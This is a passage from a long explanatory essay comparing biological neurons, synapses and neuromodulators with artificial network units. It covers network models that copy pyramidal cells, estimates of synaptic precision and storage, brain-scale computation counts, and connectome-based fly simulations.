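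The smallest of these models imitated a whole pyramidal cell with fewer parameters than the convolutional design had used for a point neuron with 100 synapses. Its structure is close to the two-layer formula with memory added. When the researchers scrambled which synapses shared a branch, the model imitated the cell less accurately, so the position of synapses on the dendritic tree carries information.

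The model's small size does not mean that the cell is a point neuron. Spieler and colleagues also fitted a leaky point neuron with 1,280 parameters, about one for each input, and it reached an AUC of only 0.912. They found that a close copy needed 10 to 20 memory units and became much worse without the hidden layer. Ujfalussy and colleagues got much better results with a weighted sum, but they studied a different type of cell and predicted its voltage, not its spikes.

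Varied timescales mattered less than one might expect, since the model still performed adequately with every memory unit's timescale fixed at about 25 milliseconds, which is typical of a cortical neuron's membrane. Spieler and colleagues warn that the memory units do not correspond to particular parts of a cell, and that the number needed depends on how accurate the copy must be.

### Human cells and rat cells

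The Jerusalem group later fixed the network's size and measured how badly it imitated different neurons, rather than enlarging it until it succeeded. Aizenbud, Yoeli and colleagues compared 12 human and 12 rat pyramidal cells in *What makes human cortical pyramidal neurons functionally complex*, a preprint that appeared in revised form in the journal *PNAS* in July 2026. The cells were computer models built on the reconstructed shapes of real cells, three from each of four depths in the cortex for each species. The researchers ran 12,000 ten-second simulations of each cell with random inputs. They adjusted the input rates to make each cell spike about once a second, so that differences in firing rate would not be mistaken for differences in complexity. Then they trained the same kind of network, with three layers of 128 units, to copy each cell.

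They converted the AUC into a score, the Functional Complexity Index:

FCI = log₁₀(1000 (1 − AUC)) / 2

A higher score means a worse copy, with an AUC of 0.999 scoring 0 and an AUC of 0.9 scoring 1. Human cells averaged 0.38 and rat cells 0.22. Inverting the formula gives AUCs of about 0.994 and 0.997. The network therefore ranked the wrong millisecond higher in about 0.6% of pairs for a typical human cell and 0.3% for a typical rat cell.

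The difference between human and rat neurons is clear in these models. *FCI neuron TCNs* (2026), the researchers' release of their trained networks, lists the individual scores, and the lowest human score (0.31) is above the highest rat score (0.25). Smaller differences are less reliable. For one rat layer 5 cell, three training runs that differed only in their random starting weights gave scores of 0.25, 0.27 and 0.31. Aizenbud and colleagues report that rat layer 5 cells are more complex than those in layer 2/3, but the difference is only just statistically significant.

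Of 58 measurements of the cells' shape, the total surface area of the dendrites predicted the score best, accounting for 74% of the variation on its own. Adding the length of the longest branch between two forks raised this to 81%. The number of such branches accounted for only 29%. Aizenbud and colleagues suggest that a larger tree lets distant regions process their inputs semi-independently. Another possible explanation is that cells with longer dendrites give the network more inputs to process, because the models have one excitatory and one inhibitory synapse on every micrometre of dendrite. With only 24 cells and 58 measurements to choose from, the results for combinations of several features are weak evidence. The researchers could explain the scores completely with 23 features, but 23 features and a constant can fit any 24 numbers.

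The type of synapse also affected the scores. When the researchers gave all 24 cells rat synapses, the human cells still scored higher on average, but by less. Human synapses in the models pass more current through their NMDA receptors, and those receptors respond more steeply to voltage. Changing both properties together clearly raised the scores, but changing either one alone barely did. The settings for human synapses come from Eyal and colleagues, whose models predicted the large currents and the steep response, so part of the species difference depends on earlier modelling. Aizenbud and colleagues also cite a study that disagrees about the human receptors.

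The models' dendrites are passive apart from the synapses, because few models of active dendrites have been checked against experiments. The models therefore lack the shrinking calcium spikes that Gidon and colleagues found in human cells, and including them might raise or lower the scores. The score is also meaningful only relative to the chosen network. A more powerful network would copy every cell well and reduce the differences between scores, while a weaker one would exaggerate them. Networks with two and seven layers ranked the cells in nearly the same order as the three-layer one, which supports the ranking but not any particular score.

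The university's press release, AlphaGalileo's *The Secret of Human Intelligence May Lie in the Power*, goes well beyond this. It says a single human neuron has computational capabilities "equivalent to those of a deep neural network", and compares human neurons with those of "other mammals", though the study compared them only with those of rats. The study's own results don't fit well with the idea that a neuron needs five to eight layers. The three-layer network copied every human cell with an AUC above 0.991, the level that took seven layers for the rat cell in 2020. This doesn't show that human cells are easier to copy, because the two studies used different inputs and the later one used simpler dendrites. The number of layers is also a poor guide to a network's size. Going by the released files, each three-layer network has roughly 15 million weights, more than the seven-layer one.

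### What a dendritic tree could learn

A neuron can be hard to copy without being good at anything, since a chaotic device would also score high on the index. Jones and Kording (2020), in *Can Single Neurons Solve MNIST?*, tested more directly what a dendritic tree could learn to do. They built a tree-shaped network in which each unit receives exactly two inputs and passes its output towards a single unit at the base, which represents the cell body. Unlike a real dendrite, the network has no ion channels and no dynamics over time. They trained it to tell apart two classes of images from each of seven standard datasets, choosing the two classes that a linear classifier, their stand-in for a point neuron, separated least accurately.

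On handwritten digits, the tree classified 92% of the images correctly, compared with 88% for the linear classifier. Real axons often make several synapses on the same neuron, so Jones and Kording also fed the image into several copies of the tree joined at the base. With 32 copies, accuracy rose to 96%, close to the 97% of an ordinary two-layer network with about as many parameters. But 32 is far more than the roughly four synapses that one axon makes onto one neuron, according to the anatomical work they cite. On handwritten letters, the advantage over the linear classifier was much larger. One tree reached 85% and 32 trees reached 99%, while the linear classifier reached 58%.

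On colour photographs of cats and dogs from the CIFAR-10 collection, however, the tree got only 56% right and the 32 copies 58%, where guessing gives 50%. Telling cats from dogs is also the example the 2026 press release gives of what a single human neuron can do. Ordinary networks of matching size did no better than the tree, so the poor results were due to the network's small size rather than its tree shape.

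The training also went beyond what biology is known to allow. Jones and Kording adjusted every weight in the tree, including those between branches, using errors computed for the whole network. If a neuron learns mainly at its synapses, it can probably reach only some of the solutions this training can find. The same caution applies to the ELM neuron. Spieler and colleagues trained it on long sequences, and it beat some much larger networks at telling whether a path connects two dots in an image read one pixel at a time. But that version had 150 memory units and about 100,000 parameters, far more than it needed to copy the cortical cell.

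### From one neuron to a whole brain

If a copy of one neuron has P parameters, each parameter costs about one multiplication and one addition per time step. At 1,000 steps per second and 86 billion neurons, the whole brain would take

2 × P × 1,000 × 86 × 10⁹ FLOP/s

With 5,000 parameters per neuron this comes to 8.6 × 10^17, or about 10^18 FLOP/s. With 5 million it comes to about 10^21. Both are realistic sizes for a copy of the same simulated cell at the same accuracy. Dividing by the brain's 20 watts carries the factor of a thousand straight into its apparent efficiency, although nothing about the neuron has changed. The actual models spread even further:

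| Copy of the rat layer 5 cell | Parameters | AUC | FLOP/s for 86 billion copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | about 10 million | 0.991 | 1.7 × 10^21 |
| Long short-term memory network | 266,000 | about 0.991 | 4.6 × 10^19 |
| ELM neuron | 53,000 | about 0.991 | 9.1 × 10^18 |
| ELM neuron with branches | 5,329 | 0.9915 | 9.2 × 10^17 |
| Leaky point neuron | 1,280 | 0.912 | 2.2 × 10^17 |

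These totals treat every neuron as a large pyramidal cell, but most of the brain's neurons are tiny granule cells in the cerebellum, with only a few short dendrites each. This alone probably makes the totals too high.

The simulated cell received about 16,000 synaptic events a second. The convolutional network performs about 10 billion MACs each second, or 625,000 per event, and the smallest ELM neuron performs 5.3 million, or about 330 per event. A leaky point neuron by definition does one weighted addition for each arriving spike, but a computer that processes every input at every time step performs 80 MACs per event to run it. The other 79 multiply a weight by zero, because about 99% of the inputs are silent in any given millisecond. Copying the pyramidal cell takes about four times as many MACs as running a point neuron with the same time step if the smallest ELM neuron is used, and nearly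 8,000 times as many if the convolutional network is used.

The size of the network needed to imitate a neuron thus depends on the network's design as well as on the neuron. In 2020, Beniaguev and colleagues called the size of their network an "upper bound" and noted that a much smaller one might exist. Three years later, Spieler and colleagues found one nearly 2,000 times smaller, and nobody has shown that theirs is the smallest possible.

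Even the smallest network that accurately imitates a neuron could do more than the brain needs, because all these models had to reproduce spikes to the millisecond. If downstream neurons respond only to how many spikes arrive within 50 milliseconds, a model could do the same job without the exact timing, perhaps with little more than the two-layer formula. How much timing matters probably varies between brain areas and tasks. Holding an arm still, for example, doesn't depend on timing differences of well under a millisecond, as locating a sound does.

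However, the bound applies only to what the simulation contains. The simulated cells do not learn, and no neuromodulators act on them. *Capturing Membrane Dynamics and Spike Timing of Human Neurons at Scale* (2026), which trained networks to copy simulations of inhibitory neurons, found that copying error was generally not the main source of disagreement with recordings from real cells. Even a perfect copy would differ from the recordings, because the simulations did. Imitating a living neuron could therefore take more computation than these networks use, if what the simulations omit matters for what the brain does.

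## Neurotransmitters, graded voltages and noise

An artificial weight of 0.3 multiplies its input by 0.3 every time, but the weight of a biological synapse is only the average effect of a synaptic event. Most spikes that reach the synapse have no effect on the next cell. When one does, the size of the effect depends on the synapse's activity over the previous few seconds and on which chemicals are in the surrounding tissue. Some of these complications mean that a synaptic event does more computation than a MAC, and others mean that it does less.

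### How a synapse releases transmitter

Only a few vesicles, the sacs that hold neurotransmitter, are ready for use at any moment. *Molecular Machines Regulating the Release Probability of Synaptic Vesicles* (Körber and Kuner, 2016) describes how proteins move a vesicle to the release site, attach it to the cell's outer membrane, and prepare it to merge with the membrane almost instantly. When a spike then lets calcium into the end of the axon, the calcium binds to a sensor on the vesicle and triggers the merger.

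This often fails to happen. At a typical synapse in the forebrain, according to Körber and Kuner, only about 15% of arriving spikes release a vesicle. The probability differs greatly between synapses, from below 0.1 to above 0.9. It even differs between synapses on the same axon, which all receive the same spikes. If a synapse has n ready vesicles and each has a probability p of being released, the probability that a spike releases at least one is

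P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

*Independent Regulation of Basal Neurotransmitter Release Efficacy* (Ermolyuk, Alder and colleagues, 2012) measured the number of ready vesicles and p, the chance that a spike releases any one of them, at synapses in cultured hippocampal neurons. The researchers filled the vesicles with a fluorescent dye that escapes on release, and used a second dye to track calcium. The average p was 0.04. At that value, a synapse with five ready vesicles responds to 18% of spikes. Doubling either the number of vesicles or p raises this to 34%. Ermolyuk and colleagues found that the two quantities vary independently along a single axon and contribute about equally to the differences between its synapses. Larger synapses have more ready vesicles, while synapses that let in more calcium have a higher p.

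Several contacts between two cells only partly remove the randomness. With ten release sites that each work 10% of the time, all ten fail on 35% of spikes. *Presynaptic stochasticity improves energy efficiency and helps alleviate the stability-plasticity dilemma* gives a similar range, 30 to 40%, from recordings of hippocampal and cortical cells. One proposed benefit, named in the title, is that a synapse saves energy by often staying silent.

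### Synapses with equal weights can behave differently

Suppose synapse A releases transmitter on 10% of spikes and raises the next cell's voltage by 0.9 millivolts when it does. Synapse B releases transmitter on 90% of spikes and raises the voltage by 0.1 millivolts. Both have an average effect of 0.09 millivolts per spike, so a model with one weight per synapse represents them identically, even though they respond very differently to two spikes in quick succession.

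A spike briefly changes a synapse in two ways. The synapse weakens because it has used up some of its ready vesicles, which is called depression, and its probability of release rises, which is called facilitation. *Theoretical models of synaptic short term plasticity* describes a simple rule for facilitation. Each spike raises the release probability from P to P + a(1 − P), where a is a constant between 0 and 1, and the probability then decays to its resting value, typically over tens of milliseconds.

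Suppose a is 0.2, the decay time constant is 50 milliseconds, and a second spike arrives 20 milliseconds after the first. At synapse A, the release probability has risen to 0.22 and on average 90% of the ready vesicles remain, so the expected effect doubles to 0.18 millivolts. At synapse B, the probability can hardly rise and only 10% of the vesicles remain, so the expected effect drops to 0.009 millivolts if the synapse has no time to restock. The weights of the two synapses, which were equal at the start, now differ by a factor of twenty.

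Real synapses follow this pattern. *Short-term plasticity and modulation of synaptic transmission* reports that synapses with a high release probability tend to depress and those with a low probability usually facilitate. Both effects can last from hundreds of milliseconds to seconds, and slower forms of strengthening last for minutes. The cause of depression is fairly clear, but the cause of facilitation isn't. Facilitation was once attributed to calcium left over from the first spike adding to the calcium from the second. According to *A theory of synaptic transmission*, the measured amount of leftover calcium would increase release by only about 2%, so something else must be involved.

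These changes let a synapse respond to patterns in time. A facilitating synapse transmits bursts but filters out most single spikes, so it can pick out the bursts that a pyramidal neuron produces when both ends of the cell are active together. To imitate this, a computer would need to store only two extra numbers per synapse, the release probability and the remaining vesicles, and perform perhaps a dozen arithmetic operations per synaptic event to update them. A MAC is two operations, so including short-term plasticity multiplies the number of operations needed to imitate an event by roughly seven.

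### How many bits a synapse stores

A weight in a computer has a known precision, such as 8 bits, which allows 256 values. The best-known estimate for a synapse is 4.7 bits, or 26 values. Bartol, Bromer and colleagues (2015) made this estimate in *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity*, using electron microscope images to reconstruct a block of rat hippocampus 6 micrometres wide and 5 deep. Nobody can measure the strength of a synapse in dead tissue, so they instead measured the volume of the spine head, the rounded end of the knob on which the synapse sits. Larger heads have more receptors and face more vesicles.

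Occasionally one axon makes two synapses on the same dendrite. Both have received the same spikes, and the dendrite around them has had much the same activity. If this history determines a synapse's size, the two should be the same size, and any difference between them shows how imprecise the process is. Bartol and colleagues found 17 usable pairs in three rats. The synapses in each pair were very similar in size, with a median coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) of 0.083, compared with 0.39 for synapses that one axon made on different dendrites.

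The largest spine head had 60 times the volume of the smallest. Bartol and colleagues counted two sizes as distinct if an ideal observer could tell them apart 69% of the time, a common standard in studies of perception. With a coefficient of variation of 0.083, each size then has to be about 17% larger than the one below. The number of sizes that fit into the range is

N = log 60 / log 1.17 ≈ 26

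and log₂ 26 is 4.7 bits.

Some of the same researchers later revised the calculation in *Synaptic Information Storage Capacity Measured With Information Theory* (Samavat, Bartol and colleagues, 2024). They sorted all 288 spine heads in the block into non-overlapping bins and got 24 sizes, give or take about five, and between 4.1 and 4.6 bits. They also showed that the original method was fragile, because adding one unusually large spine from an older dataset would have raised its count from 26 sizes to 39. Adding the same spine raises the new method's count only from 24 to 25.

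Results from the dentate gyrus, another part of the hippocampus, raise a more serious problem. *Long-term potentiation expands information content of hippocampal dentate gyrus synapses* (Bromer, Bartol and colleagues, 2018) applied the 2015 method there and found 6.5 sizes, or 2.7 bits. After electrical stimulation that strengthens synapses, the figure rose to 12.9 sizes, or 3.7 bits. But in the unstimulated tissue, spines that shared an axon and a dendrite were no more alike in size than spines paired at random, with a coefficient of variation of 0.46 for both. These spines therefore gave no evidence that their history had set their size, yet the formula still produced 2.7 bits. The formula measures how many sizes could be told apart, which is an estimate of stored information only where spines that share an axon and a dendrite match in size.

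Karbowski and Urban (2023), in *Information encoded in volumes and areas of dendritic spines is nearly maximal*, used published spine sizes from several mammals and brain regions. They compared the variation in size across spines with the random fluctuations of a single spine, and got about 2.3 to 3.5 bits from volume or surface area. This too is a capacity, and doesn't show that a brain stores anything useful in it.

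The figure may be even lower in the cortex. *Binary and analog variation of synapses between cortical pyramidal neurons* (Dorkenwald, Turner et al., 2022) mapped 1,960 synapses among 334 pyramidal cells in a mouse's visual cortex. The synapses' sizes fitted a model in which each synapse is in either a "small" or a "large" state, plus continuous variation. In 160 cases, one cell made exactly two synapses on another. The two synapses were usually in the same state, but their sizes were otherwise unrelated. If the cells' shared history sets only the state, each synapse stores less than one bit about that history, and the rest of the variation in size could be random drift.

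Dorkenwald and colleagues call their argument for switch-like synapses tentative. The two states disappeared when they included synapses from other kinds of cells, and the evidence for two separate peaks was only just statistically significant. The paired synapses in Bartol's rat study lay within a few micrometres of each other on one dendrite, while half of Dorkenwald's pairs were more than 46 micrometres apart, often on different branches. Distant branches can have different local activity, so some of the size variation that paired synapses don't share may still be memory. A few bits per synapse is a reasonable working figure, but 4.7 bits is near the top of the plausible range for storage in synapse size.

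A synapse's location can also store information. *Structural Synaptic Plasticity Has High Memory Capacity* points out that if a new synapse could grow on any of n target cells, its location can store up to log₂ n bits. With 1,000 possible targets, that is about 10 bits, more than twice what Bartol and colleagues found in synapse size. Artificial networks usually have a fixed pattern of connections and store everything they learn in the weights.

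Even where a synapse holds 4.7 bits, a single spike cannot reveal them, because its only immediate effect is that transmitter is released or not. Bartol and colleagues calculated how many spikes it takes to average out this randomness:

n = (1 − P) / (P × CV²)

Here P is the release probability and CV is the target coefficient of variation, 0.083. Reaching that target takes 145 spikes when P is 0.5. When P is 0.1, it takes 1,306 spikes, or about 22 minutes at one spike per second. They used the formula to estimate how long a synapse must average its own activity to set its size this precisely. The next cell would need the same number of spikes to register the synapse's strength to that precision, whereas a chip uses every bit of a stored weight in every MAC.

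### What "analog" means for a neuron

Neurons have both analog and digital features, though people often call the brain analog and some conclude that neurons calculate with unlimited precision. The voltage in a dendrite is analog because it can take any value within a range. A spike is all-or-nothing, like a digital pulse, but it can occur at any moment, whereas a digital chip works in steps set by a clock. *Past and Future of Analog-Digital Modulation of Synaptic Transmission* (Zbili and Debanne, 2019) reviews evidence that voltage changes too small to cause a spike alter the height and width of the next one, and so change the strength of the synapse's effect. Some neurons, including the light-sensitive cells of the eye, release transmitter in proportion to their voltage without spiking.

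But a continuous quantity carries only a limited amount of information if it is noisy. Suppose K equally strong synapses each receive one spike and release transmitter independently with probability P. The number of releases averages KP, with a standard deviation of √(KP(1 − P)). For 100 synapses at a P of 0.15, this is 15 releases, give or take 3.6. Let two input levels count as distinct if their averages are two standard deviations apart, which is roughly the standard that Bartol and colleagues used. The number of levels between no active synapses and K is then about

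√(KP / (1 − P))

This gives 4 levels for 100 synapses, or 2 bits. A thousand synapses give 13 levels, or 3.7 bits. Ten thousand, about as many as a large cortical neuron has, give 42 levels, or 5.4 bits. Doubling the number of levels, which adds one bit, requires four times as many synapses, while a digital circuit needs only one more binary digit. Other sources of noise, such as channels that open at random, lower these figures. Averaging over time raises them but slows the cell down.

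Spike timing has limits of the same kind. If a spike can fall anywhere within 100 milliseconds and the cell reproduces its timing to within one millisecond, there are 100 distinguishable moments, so the timing can carry 6.6 bits. If the cell reproduces the timing only to within 10 milliseconds, there are 10 distinguishable moments, and the timing can carry 3.3 bits.

Artificial networks need much less precision than engineers used to give them. They once ran mostly on 32-bit numbers, but current AI chips can run them on 8-bit or even 4-bit ones. Neighbouring values differ by 7 to 12.5% over most of the range in a common 8-bit floating-point format, and by 33 to 100% in the usual 4-bit format. The 17% steps that Bartol and colleagues found for synapse size lie between the two, so a synapse is about as precise as a weight on a modern chip.

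The chip multiplies by the same weight every time and usually adds up the products at a higher precision, such as 16 or 32 bits. The neuron adds up random successes and failures, and only the total is at all reliable. In this respect a synaptic event does less than even a 4-bit MAC, so counting it as a 32-bit operation overstates the brain's precision.

### Fast transmitters, neuromodulators and peptides

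The account so far fits the brain's two main fast transmitters, glutamate, which excites the receiving cell, and GABA, which usually inhibits it. Both bind to receptors that are ion channels, so they change the cell's voltage within a few milliseconds, and they act mainly on the cell directly across the gap.

Neuromodulators such as dopamine, serotonin, noradrenaline and acetylcholine mostly work through another kind of receptor, which starts a chain of chemical reactions inside the cell. These reactions can change how easily the cell spikes, how much transmitter its synapses release, or how readily its synapses change with experience. The effects build up over a fraction of a second or more and can last for minutes. But glutamate and GABA also have slow receptors, and acetylcholine and serotonin have some fast ones.

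Neuropeptides, short chains of amino acids, are the largest group, with more than a hundred known in mammals. Neurons release them from a separate type of vesicle, often away from any synapse, and they spread through the tissue to cells with a matching receptor. Most or all neurons in the mouse cortex make several neuropeptides and several neuropeptide receptors.

A neuromodulator's effect can correspond to changing the artificial unit's bias b or the steepness of its function f, or to multiplying many weights at once. The unit in the earlier example had weighted inputs of 0.8, −0.6 and 0.6, a bias of −0.1 and an output of 0.7. A modulator that halved the two excitatory weights would bring the total to 0.4 − 0.6 + 0.3 − 0.1 = 0 and silence the unit without any change in its inputs.

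### One circuit with several rhythms

The best-understood example of this in a real circuit is the crab's stomatogastric ganglion, a cluster of about 30 neurons that controls the stomach muscles used to grind and filter food. The neuroscientist Eve Marder and others have studied it for decades, partly because it keeps working in a dish and partly because it has few enough neurons for researchers to identify each one and trace its connections.

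The circuit produces two main rhythms. The pyloric rhythm, which drives the filtering, repeats about once a second. The gastric mill rhythm, which moves the stomach's teeth, takes several seconds or more per cycle. Nerve fibres from other parts of the nervous system supply the ganglion with modulators. When researchers block these fibres, the gastric mill rhythm stops and the pyloric rhythm slows down or stops. Adding a single modulator to the dish can restart the pyloric rhythm, but dopamine, serotonin and the various peptides each produce their own version, with a different speed and different dominant cells. Some neurons switch from one rhythm to the other. The modulators cause these changes by altering the strengths of the synapses and the behaviour of the ion channels, while the wiring stays the same.

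A wiring diagram of this ganglion therefore shows which rhythms are possible but not which one the crab is producing. Conversely, when Marder's laboratory simulated many versions of a simplified pyloric circuit, very different combinations of synapse strengths and ion channels produced nearly the same rhythm. So the exact value of each weight may matter less than it seems, which is another reason to doubt that brains need high precision.

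### A map of peptide signals in the worm

The crab's circuit is small and specialised. To find out how far such signals reach across an entire nervous system, Ripoll-Sánchez, Watteyne and colleagues drafted a map of peptide signalling in the millimetre-long worm *C. elegans* (*The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans*, 2023). Biologists had already mapped the worm's 302 neurons and the about 2,300 synaptic connections between them. The worm also has over 300 peptides and roughly 150 genes for known or likely peptide receptors, about as many such genes as humans have.

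The researchers inferred the signals from three kinds of data rather than observing them directly. From a laboratory screen of more than 55,000 combinations of peptide and receptor, they took 92 pairs of peptide and receptor genes where the receptor responds to the peptide at low concentrations. Measurements of gene activity showed which neurons make which peptides and receptors. Anatomical data narrowed down which neurons were close enough for a peptide to travel between them. The researchers counted two neurons as connected if one made a peptide and the other was within range and had the matching receptor.

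Ripoll-Sánchez and colleagues had to make a critical assumption about how far a peptide can travel, so they tested it. If peptides reached only neighbouring cells, every neuron with a receptor should touch a neuron that makes the right peptide. For 21 of the 23 receptors they examined, at least one neuron with the receptor touched no such neuron. The peptides must therefore travel further, unless some receptors never receive a signal. The researchers then built one map for signals within a bundle of nerve fibres and another for signals within a whole region of the body, such as the head.

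Even the shorter-range map contains 34% of all possible connections between neurons, compared with 2.5% for synapses. Only about 5% of the pairs it connects also share a synapse. The two neurons called CAN, for example, have no chemical synapses and appear almost useless on the synaptic map, yet the worm dies without them. The peptide map links them to much of the nervous system in both directions. An earlier paper, *The Multilayer Connectome of Caenorhabditis elegans* (Bentley, Branicky and colleagues, 2016), mapped the worm's monoamines, the chemical group that includes dopamine and serotonin. Unlike the peptide network, the monoamine network is star-like, with a few neurons broadcasting to many others, again mostly outside the synaptic wiring.

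These are maps of possible signals. A neuron that makes a peptide may rarely release it, and a receptor may have little effect on the cell that carries it. The peptide map also doesn't include the strength or speed of the signals. But the true network could be denser than the map, because many of the worm's receptors still have no known peptide and the researchers chose strict thresholds. The map is good evidence that synaptic wiring leaves out most of the routes by which one neuron could affect another, but it doesn't show how much these routes contribute to the worm's moment-to-moment behavior.

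### How much computation slow signals add

A dense network doesn't necessarily do much computing. Carlsmith argues in his survey that signals of this kind add little to the total because they change slowly and many cells receive the same message. A rough count supports this, but only under one important condition.

If each of the brain's 86 billion neurons responds to 100 chemical signals, and the level of each signal changes once a second, there are 8.6 × 10¹² updates per second. If neurons also spike about once a second on average, the brain's synapses receive 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synaptic events per second, one for each synapse. The chemical signals would add between 1 and 9% to that number, much less than the uncertainty in the number of synapses.

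The argument that modulators contribute little assumes that each one affects a whole neuron uniformly. But receptors for modulators also sit on individual synapses, where they change the probability of neurotransmitter release. If each synapse responded in its own way to ten modulators, once a second, there would be 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ updates per second, ten times the number of synaptic events. The slowness of modulators isn't enough to make their contribution small, because synaptic events are infrequent too. The argument therefore depends mostly on this uniformity, and nobody has measured how much the response to a modulator varies among the synapses of one neuron.

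The worm map gives some support to the idea of broadcasting. Its roughly 31,000 connections follow from a list of which neurons make which peptides and receptors, together with the distance rule. To simulate such a network, a computer could add up how much of each peptide is present in each region and apply the total to every neuron there with the right receptor. The work would grow in proportion to the number of neurons, whereas it would grow with the square of that number if each pair of neurons had its own signal.

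Modulators can give a circuit many more settings without requiring many more operations. Ten modulators that are each either high or low give one circuit 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible settings, and each could give it a different input-output function. The crab shows that such settings can matter a great deal. People often object to counting updates for this reason, but selecting a setting takes only 10 bits, and the circuit then processes the same number of synaptic events as before. Modulators add flexibility, since the same neurons and synapses can do several jobs that might otherwise need separate circuits. This makes each synapse more useful, which a count of operations per second does not capture.

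### Gating and attention in artificial networks

Artificial networks can also make a fixed set of weights do different things. The long short-term memory network that imitated a cortical neuron contains gates, units whose outputs lie between 0 and 1 and multiply other signals. An output near 0 blocks a signal, and an output near 1 lets it through. A modulator does something similar when it strengthens or weakens a group of synapses.

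Language models rely on attention. For each word, the model computes a score for every earlier word, converts the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1, and uses them as weights to combine information from those words. The stored weights stay the same, but the model computes the weights between words anew for each text. Many large models also send each word through only a small part of the network, chosen according to the word and its context. As in the crab, the effective circuit depends on the conditions as well as the wiring.

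Attention is much faster and more specific than a neuromodulator such as dopamine. It computes separate weights for every pair of words in every layer, whereas dopamine reaches many thousands of synapses with one signal that lasts for seconds. The instructions at the start of a conversation may be a closer parallel to a lasting chemical state, because they affect how a language model processes everything that follows.

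Modulators also control learning, where the parallel with artificial networks is weaker. Dopamine helps determine which recently active synapses become stronger, so a brain can change its weights while it is in use. A language model's weights normally stay fixed after training. Attention lets the model use new information from a conversation, but that information is lost when the conversation ends unless something outside the network stores it.

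A language model's FLOPs include every operation in its gates and attention, but a count of synaptic events leaves out modulators and peptides, even though the brain's 20 watts include the energy used to make, release and remove them. This omission understates the brain's operations per joule by less than 10% if modulation is mostly broadcast, but the understatement could be tenfold if modulation is specific to each synapse.

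## From the brain's wiring to learning systems

Engineers building a learning system can make each artificial unit behave like a neuron, connect simple units the way neurons connect, or change the weights by a rule like the brain's. The last two approaches can work even if the units don't behave like neurons. Convolutional networks, for example, borrow only the brain's wiring. Zador and colleagues trace them to Hubel and Wiesel's work on the layered organisation of the visual cortex, which Fukushima and later LeCun turned into a network design. Each unit takes input from a small patch of the image, and later layers combine the results over larger areas, but each unit computes an ordinary weighted sum. Copying one particular brain's wiring, neuron by neuron, is a harder test of whether simple units are enough.

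### Simple units on a fly's wiring

Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, built a network with one unit for each of 45,669 neurons in the part of the fruit fly's visual system that detects motion. A connectome, which is a map of the connections between neurons, gave them the wiring and the number of synapses in each connection. The voltage V of each unit follows

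τ dV/dt = −V + b + Σ wⱼ f(Vⱼ)

Here τ is the unit's time constant, b is its resting voltage, and f sets negative values to zero, as many artificial units do. If the inputs stay constant, V settles at b + Σ wⱼ f(Vⱼ), which is the artificial unit's weighted sum.

The map doesn't show how fast each type of neuron reacts, what its resting voltage is, or how strong a single synapse is. That left 734 unknown numbers, which the researchers set by training the network to estimate motion in film clips, without using any recordings from flies. They trained 50 versions and compared the ten best with measurements from 26 earlier studies. Experiments had already shown whether each of 32 cell types responds more to brightening or to darkening, and the median prediction was right for all 32. The networks also identified the cells that respond to movement, known as T4 and T5. They got the response of another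 type, Tm4, backwards. They also contain no electrical synapses or neuromodulators.

Some networks with the same wiring also made wrong predictions. In some of the 50 networks, a subtype called T4c correctly preferred upward motion, and the average error on the film clips was 5.297. In others it preferred downward motion, and the error was 5.316, less than half a percent worse. When the researchers filled in the unknown numbers at random, the networks still predicted the responses to brightness well, but not the preferred directions. The wiring narrowed down what the circuit could be doing, and the task narrowed it further, but together they did not fully determine it.

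Sparse wiring probably helped, because each missing connection leaves one less weight to estimate. Lappalainen and colleagues tested this on artificial networks that recognise handwritten digits. They kept each network's connection map, discarded its weights, and trained a copy from scratch. The median correlation between activity in the copy and the original was 0.85 when 10% of the possible connections existed, and 0.38 when 80% did.

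This part of the fly is also unusually easy to model with simple units. Many of its neurons are small and never spike, so a single graded voltage describes them well. The exception is CT1, a huge cell whose branches work almost independently, which the researchers modelled with a separate compartment for each column of the eye.

Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, modelled 127,400 neurons of the fly's brain without any training. Each is a leaky point neuron that spikes when its voltage has risen by 7 millivolts. An arriving spike adds 0.275 millivolts per synapse to a driving signal, which fades with a time constant of 5 milliseconds. The voltage follows that signal with a time constant of 20 milliseconds. With these values, about 160 synapses must deliver spikes at the same moment to make a resting neuron fire.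 The researchers were free to choose only the 0.275 millivolts.

Stimulating the model's sugar-sensing neurons activated the motor neuron that lifts the fly's proboscis, its feeding tube. With shuffled connection weights, this happened in only one of 100 simulations. The researchers then used light to switch on 106 types of neuron, one at a time, in living flies. The model had predicted that 11 types would make the fly extend its proboscis, and 10 of them did. So did four of the other 95. The model was therefore right about 95% of the types, but predicting "no" every time would have been right about 87%, because most types had no such effect. Of all 164 predictions that the researchers could test, 91% were correct, or 84% without this experiment. Some of the correct predictions were new findings. For example, the model predicted that a group of taste neurons previously linked to attraction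 would suppress feeding, and tests in flies confirmed it.

The model's mistakes in the light experiment involved inhibitory and neuromodulatory cells. Its neurons are all silent until something excites them, so an inhibitory neuron has nothing to suppress. One inhibitory type makes real flies extend the proboscis, perhaps by silencing a second inhibitory cell, and the model cannot reproduce that. Another type the model missed seems to act through peptides, since blocking peptide processing in those cells had the same effect as silencing them.

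In *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (October 2026), Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues applied the same point neurons, with the same settings, to a map that includes the nerve cord. They put the resulting network of 172,433 neurons into a simulated body, which reached 95% of 32 odour sources placed behind walls. It reached 18% when the researchers shuffled each neuron's partners but kept the number and signs of its connections, and 2% when they replayed the original leg commands with the senses switched off. The researchers wrote the rules that turn motor activity into steps and turns, but the shuffled network used the same rules, so the difference between the original and shuffled networks must come from the wiring.

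Outside the body, only seven of 15 pathways with known roles fully met the researchers' criteria. The neuron that triggers the fly's escape jump makes just 13 chemical synapses on the motor neuron for the jump muscle, and in the model it could not drive that cell. In a real fly, electrical junctions also connect the two. The pathway worked after the researchers manually added the equivalent of 104 synapses on each side. An odour also activated 68% of the model's Kenyon cells, which store odour memories, compared with 5 to 10% in real flies, and the activity continued after the input stopped. The researchers had to cut one class of synapse to 15% of its mapped strength to bring the response into the natural range.

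Fly connectomes have also inspired many less careful demonstrations. After the release of a male fly's connectome in 2026, videos of virtual flies playing computer games spread widely. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, Mineault (2026) looked for the code behind these videos and found that most of the demonstrations did not run a full loop from sensation to movement. The virtual fly playing Beat Saber had learned one music track and made little use of what it saw.

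### The worm that is still hard to simulate

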